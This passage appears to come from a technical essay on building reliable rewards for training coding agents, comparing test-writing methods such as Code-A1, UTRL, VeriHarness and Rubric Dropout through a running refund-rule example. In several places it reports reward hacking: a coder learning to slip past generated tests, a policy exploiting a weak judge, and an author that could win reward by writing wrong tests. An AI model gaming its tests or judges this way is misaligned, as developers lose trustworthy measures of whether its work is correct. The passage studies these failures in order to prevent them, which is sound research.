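| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 leads either alternative by at most 1.5 points. More usefully, it shows that a test writer with the same origins as the coder provided a reward at least as good as the dataset's tests. For the smallest coder, hiding the code from the test writer lowered the score from 57.0% to 55.0%. This seems to contradict Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that seeing the code did harm. But in Code-A1 a reference solution sets the expected outputs, so faulty code can guide the choice of inputs without corrupting those outputs.

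**The reference solution removes most of the competence problem.** Training raised the 7-billion-parameter test writer's share of correct tests on a separate benchmark from 27.7% to only 36.8%. A model that is wrong this often would be a poor source of reward by itself, but its wrong answers did no direct harm during training because the reference solution replaced them.

Correcting a wrong test is also better than discarding it. In the invented example where the two authors tie, each wrong test that a faulty program passes reduces the correct program's lead by one. Discarding the test removes that loss. If only two answers are possible, correcting the test turns the loss into a gain, because the faulty program then fails and the correct one passes. The table gives the average lead per test written.

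| What happens to wrong tests | Same-family author | Unrelated author |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Discarded | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Corrected | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Correction helps the same-family author more because its wrong tests point to the agent's mistakes. Its test for 13 hours' notice wrongly expects a refund. Once corrected to expect none, the test catches the calendar-day bug. Correcting the unrelated author's time-zone test stops it from rejecting good services but doesn't expose anything the agent gets wrong. Neither correction adds a case the author never thought of.

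Code-A1 requires a reference solution for every training problem, and the booking service has none. Without one, rewarding an author for making the agent fail would be dangerous, because the author could earn the reward by writing tests with wrong answers, which correct programs fail. Code-A1's tests are also limited to single function calls, which excludes services that keep records between requests. For the refund rule alone, though, a person could write a reference solution in a few lines that convert both times to one time zone and subtract. If the person reads the rule correctly, that solution would correct every refund test from either author.

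### Training a model to write tests

A model can get better at writing tests without becoming stronger overall. In *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write tests with a method called UTRL. The model is given only the problem. A test counts as valid if a reference solution passes it, and the model's main reward is the share of a coder's programs that fail at least one valid test. If four of six programs fail, the reward is 0.67. A second reward is the share of the model's tests that are valid. Suites below a minimum length are scored as if they had that length, so the model can't score well by writing a single trivial test.

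Lee and colleagues then used tests from different models to choose the best of 32 programs for each of 945 contest problems. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct.

| Test writer | Choosing among Qwen3-8B's programs | Choosing among Qwen3-14B's programs |
|---|---|---|
| None (average program) | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 11.7% | 13.7% |
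| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with UTRL | 14.9% | 17.3% |
| Official tests | 20.3% | 24.2% |

Training the small author raised the 8-billion-parameter coder's accuracy by 5.1 points, while using an untrained author eight times as large raised it by 1.9. The trained author also beat GPT-4.1, a much more capable general model, but remained well behind the official tests.

Lee and colleagues also trained a Qwen3-4B coder on tests from three sources. It solved 15.3% of the problems after training on tests by the UTRL test writer, 15.9% after official tests, and less than 12% after tests by GPT-4o. The UTRL test writer, a small model from the coder's own family, gave a better reward than the larger, unrelated GPT-4o. This shows little about the effect of family, because the UTRL writer had special training and a check against the reference solution removed its invalid tests.

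The coder also learned to get past the tests. After its first round of training, the share of its programs that the tests caught fell from 63% to 38%. More training for the test writer raised the share to 45%, and a third round did not notably improve it. The share would probably fall faster with an author that stays fixed while the agent trains.

Related methods also need some trusted source of answers. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, notes that UTRL still depends on reference programs. *ATGen* (2025) checks expected outputs against a reference solution, and *CURE* trains without reference code but uses tests known to be correct. *TestSmith* avoids human-written test suites by planting bugs in programs and rewarding tests that find them. Developers need these trusted sources mainly during training, since a model trained with UTRL needs only the problem statement to write tests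 for a new task.

Such training could make the unrelated author in the booking example competitive with the same-family author. If it raised the unrelated author's share of correct tests from 70% to 80%, the margin would be 0.46, compared with 0.39 for the same-family author. Even if wrong work passed 40% of the unrelated author's wrong tests, as the measurements of real models suggest, the margin would be 0.40. It is unknown whether training on contest problems would teach a model to handle refund rules and time zones. A developer would do better to train the author on service rules with known answers.

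### Giving the author evidence to check

A model can also correct some of its own misunderstandings if it can consult something outside itself. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that judge and revise finished work, not models that write criteria. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made ten attempts at tasks such as writing legal memos and completing financial spreadsheets. Each model then checked its own attempts using the source files and tools for searching and calculation, without a rubric or reference answer.

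The model checks the attempts in separate conversations. In one, it looks for claims on which they differ and consults the sources to settle them. In another, it looks for evidence against claims that all ten share. In a third, it reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and revises it.

| Average score on five benchmarks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
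| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Best attempt, chosen with tools but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Best attempt, chosen with VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Best attempt, chosen and revised with VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The full procedure raised Gemini's score by 6.2 points and Claude's by 6.4. Voting added less than a point because it provides no information beyond what the attempts already contain. Access to the sources helped, but the model also needed guidance on what to check. Without VeriHarness's written checklists, Claude's score fell from 56.1 to 53.8.

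Disagreement between attempts was the most useful clue. On one benchmark, when Claude's attempts differed on a claim, at least one version was correct 74% of the time, but the most common version was correct only 47% of the time. Selection gained 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts differed and 0.6 points where they all gave the same answer. However, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong.

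The model upheld many of these shared errors when directly challenged. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct earlier step and missed a later mistake. Zhang and colleagues could reduce such failures with experience from graded tasks. When Claude wrote new checklists based on its graded failures, it scored 11.0 points higher on other tasks in one benchmark and 5.7 points higher in another than it did without checklists. Claude included a warning in some of these checklists that a recalculation matching all the attempts does not confirm the answer. That lesson came from an external grader, which had marked the shared answers wrong.

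A criterion author could use the same approach before training begins. The developer would have the author work out each expected refund several times and look up any case where the answers differ. The time-zone mistake is easy to fix, because a standard date library gives the correct 27 hours even if the author doesn't know how to calculate it. The calendar-day mistake is harder to fix if the author makes it every time. A date library would give 13 hours for the Monday evening cancellation, but an author that isn't counting hours has no reason to use one. A record of a past customer who was refused a refund at 13 hours' notice would reveal the mistake, if one existed and the author looked for it.

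Choosing an attempt with VeriHarness cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and revising it cost about three times as much, not counting the cost of generating the ten attempts. A developer who uses this method to check an author's criteria pays once per task, but one who uses it for judging pays again whenever the policy produces new work. VeriHarness also doesn't score individual attempts, so a developer can't use it directly as a reward.

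### Using both authors

Using two authors can also help because each may catch errors the other misses. In Song's experiment, pairs of reviewers from different models found more planted errors than pairs from the same model. The simplest way to combine two authors' criteria is to require a service to pass every test from both, which reduces false passes but increases false rejections.

Suppose each of the tied authors writes one test, and the tests pass or fail independently. Wrong work then passes both tests 16% of the time, compared with 51% for the same-family author's test alone and 31% for the unrelated author's. Correct work fails at least one test 37% of the time, compared with 10% and 30%. The margin between the pass rates for correct and wrong work rises from 0.39 to 0.47. But if each author writes five tests, correct work passes all ten only 10% of the time, and the margin falls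 to 0.10. The same-family author's five tests alone would give a margin of 0.56.

The booking example is even worse, because one author expects a refund for the 13-hour cancellation and the other doesn't. If both test that case, no service can pass both tests, so the agent would learn nothing from the task.

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed avoids this and also helps with the bug that the agent shares with the same-family author. In the earlier two-bug example, that author's margin was −0.01 for the calendar-day bug and 0.79 for the other bug. If the unrelated author has a margin of 0.39 for both, an equal mix of their tests gives margins of 0.19 and 0.59. The average is still 0.39, but the reward now clearly discourages the calendar-day bug too.

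A developer can also use one author to screen the other's tests. The screening author works out the expected result from the input alone, and the developer keeps the test if the two answers match. The screening author's independence matters even more than its accuracy. Suppose the same-family author is right about 90 of 100 refund decisions and the unrelated author, which screens them, is right about 70. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 66 tests, of which 63 (95%) are correct. If the unrelated author shares eight of the other's ten mistakes, they agree on 76 tests, of which 68 (89%) are correct, slightly worse than the 90% without screening.

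Discarding every disputed test would also discard the most useful ones. The two authors disagree about both the 13-hour and the 27-hour cancellation, and without those tests the calendar-day bug would go unnoticed. The developer should instead settle each disagreement by asking a person or looking up the answer. If the authors' mistakes are independent, that means 34 decisions per hundred tests, many of which would depend on the same few rules. Only the three tests that both authors get wrong would remain wrong.

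Automatic screening can be cheaper but less reliable. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict, without running any code, whether a new test would run successfully, cover more of the program and catch more planted bugs. The model's average F1 score was 0.69, which is good enough to decide which tests to inspect first but too low to accept or reject tests on its predictions alone. It also learned from the results of running tests on existing projects, so a test that expected a project's buggy behavior counted as correct. Such a model can filter out broken tests but can't detect whether a test's author misread the specification.

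### Changing the criteria during training

The methods above change the criteria before the policy trains on them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the criteria fixed and leaves out a random selection of them at each training step, which makes them harder to exploit. All attempts at the same task are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

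They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the same weak verifier that Mahmoud and colleagues' policy had learned to exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the models' answers to questions from other datasets. The table shows the scores it gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Criteria left out | Best score in training | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
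| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline after the peak but did not stop it. On science questions, the score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. On medical questions, leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, probably because too few remained to cover what makes a good answer.

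Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped them together. They report that this raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the only setting with two runs of each method, and in the earlier pair of runs, dropping criteria separately scored 1.1 points higher. The two runs that dropped criteria separately differed by 3.1 points, so the small medical gains in the table could also be chance. The 7-point gain on science questions is more convincing.

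Yang and colleagues tested dropout on rubrics, but it might also help when a program must pass every test in a suite, because a smaller set of tests is less likely to include a wrong one. If each step used three of the unrelated author's five tests, chosen at random, that author's margin would rise from 0.17 to 0.31. The same-family author's margin would rise only from 0.56 to 0.60, because fewer of its tests are wrong.

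Dropout can stop the agent from relying on one badly written criterion that would otherwise appear at every step, but it doesn't correct wrong criteria or add missing ones. On average, before the scores are standardized, it reduces every criterion's influence by the same proportion. If all the refund tests share the calendar-day mistake, every random selection of them will reward that mistake.
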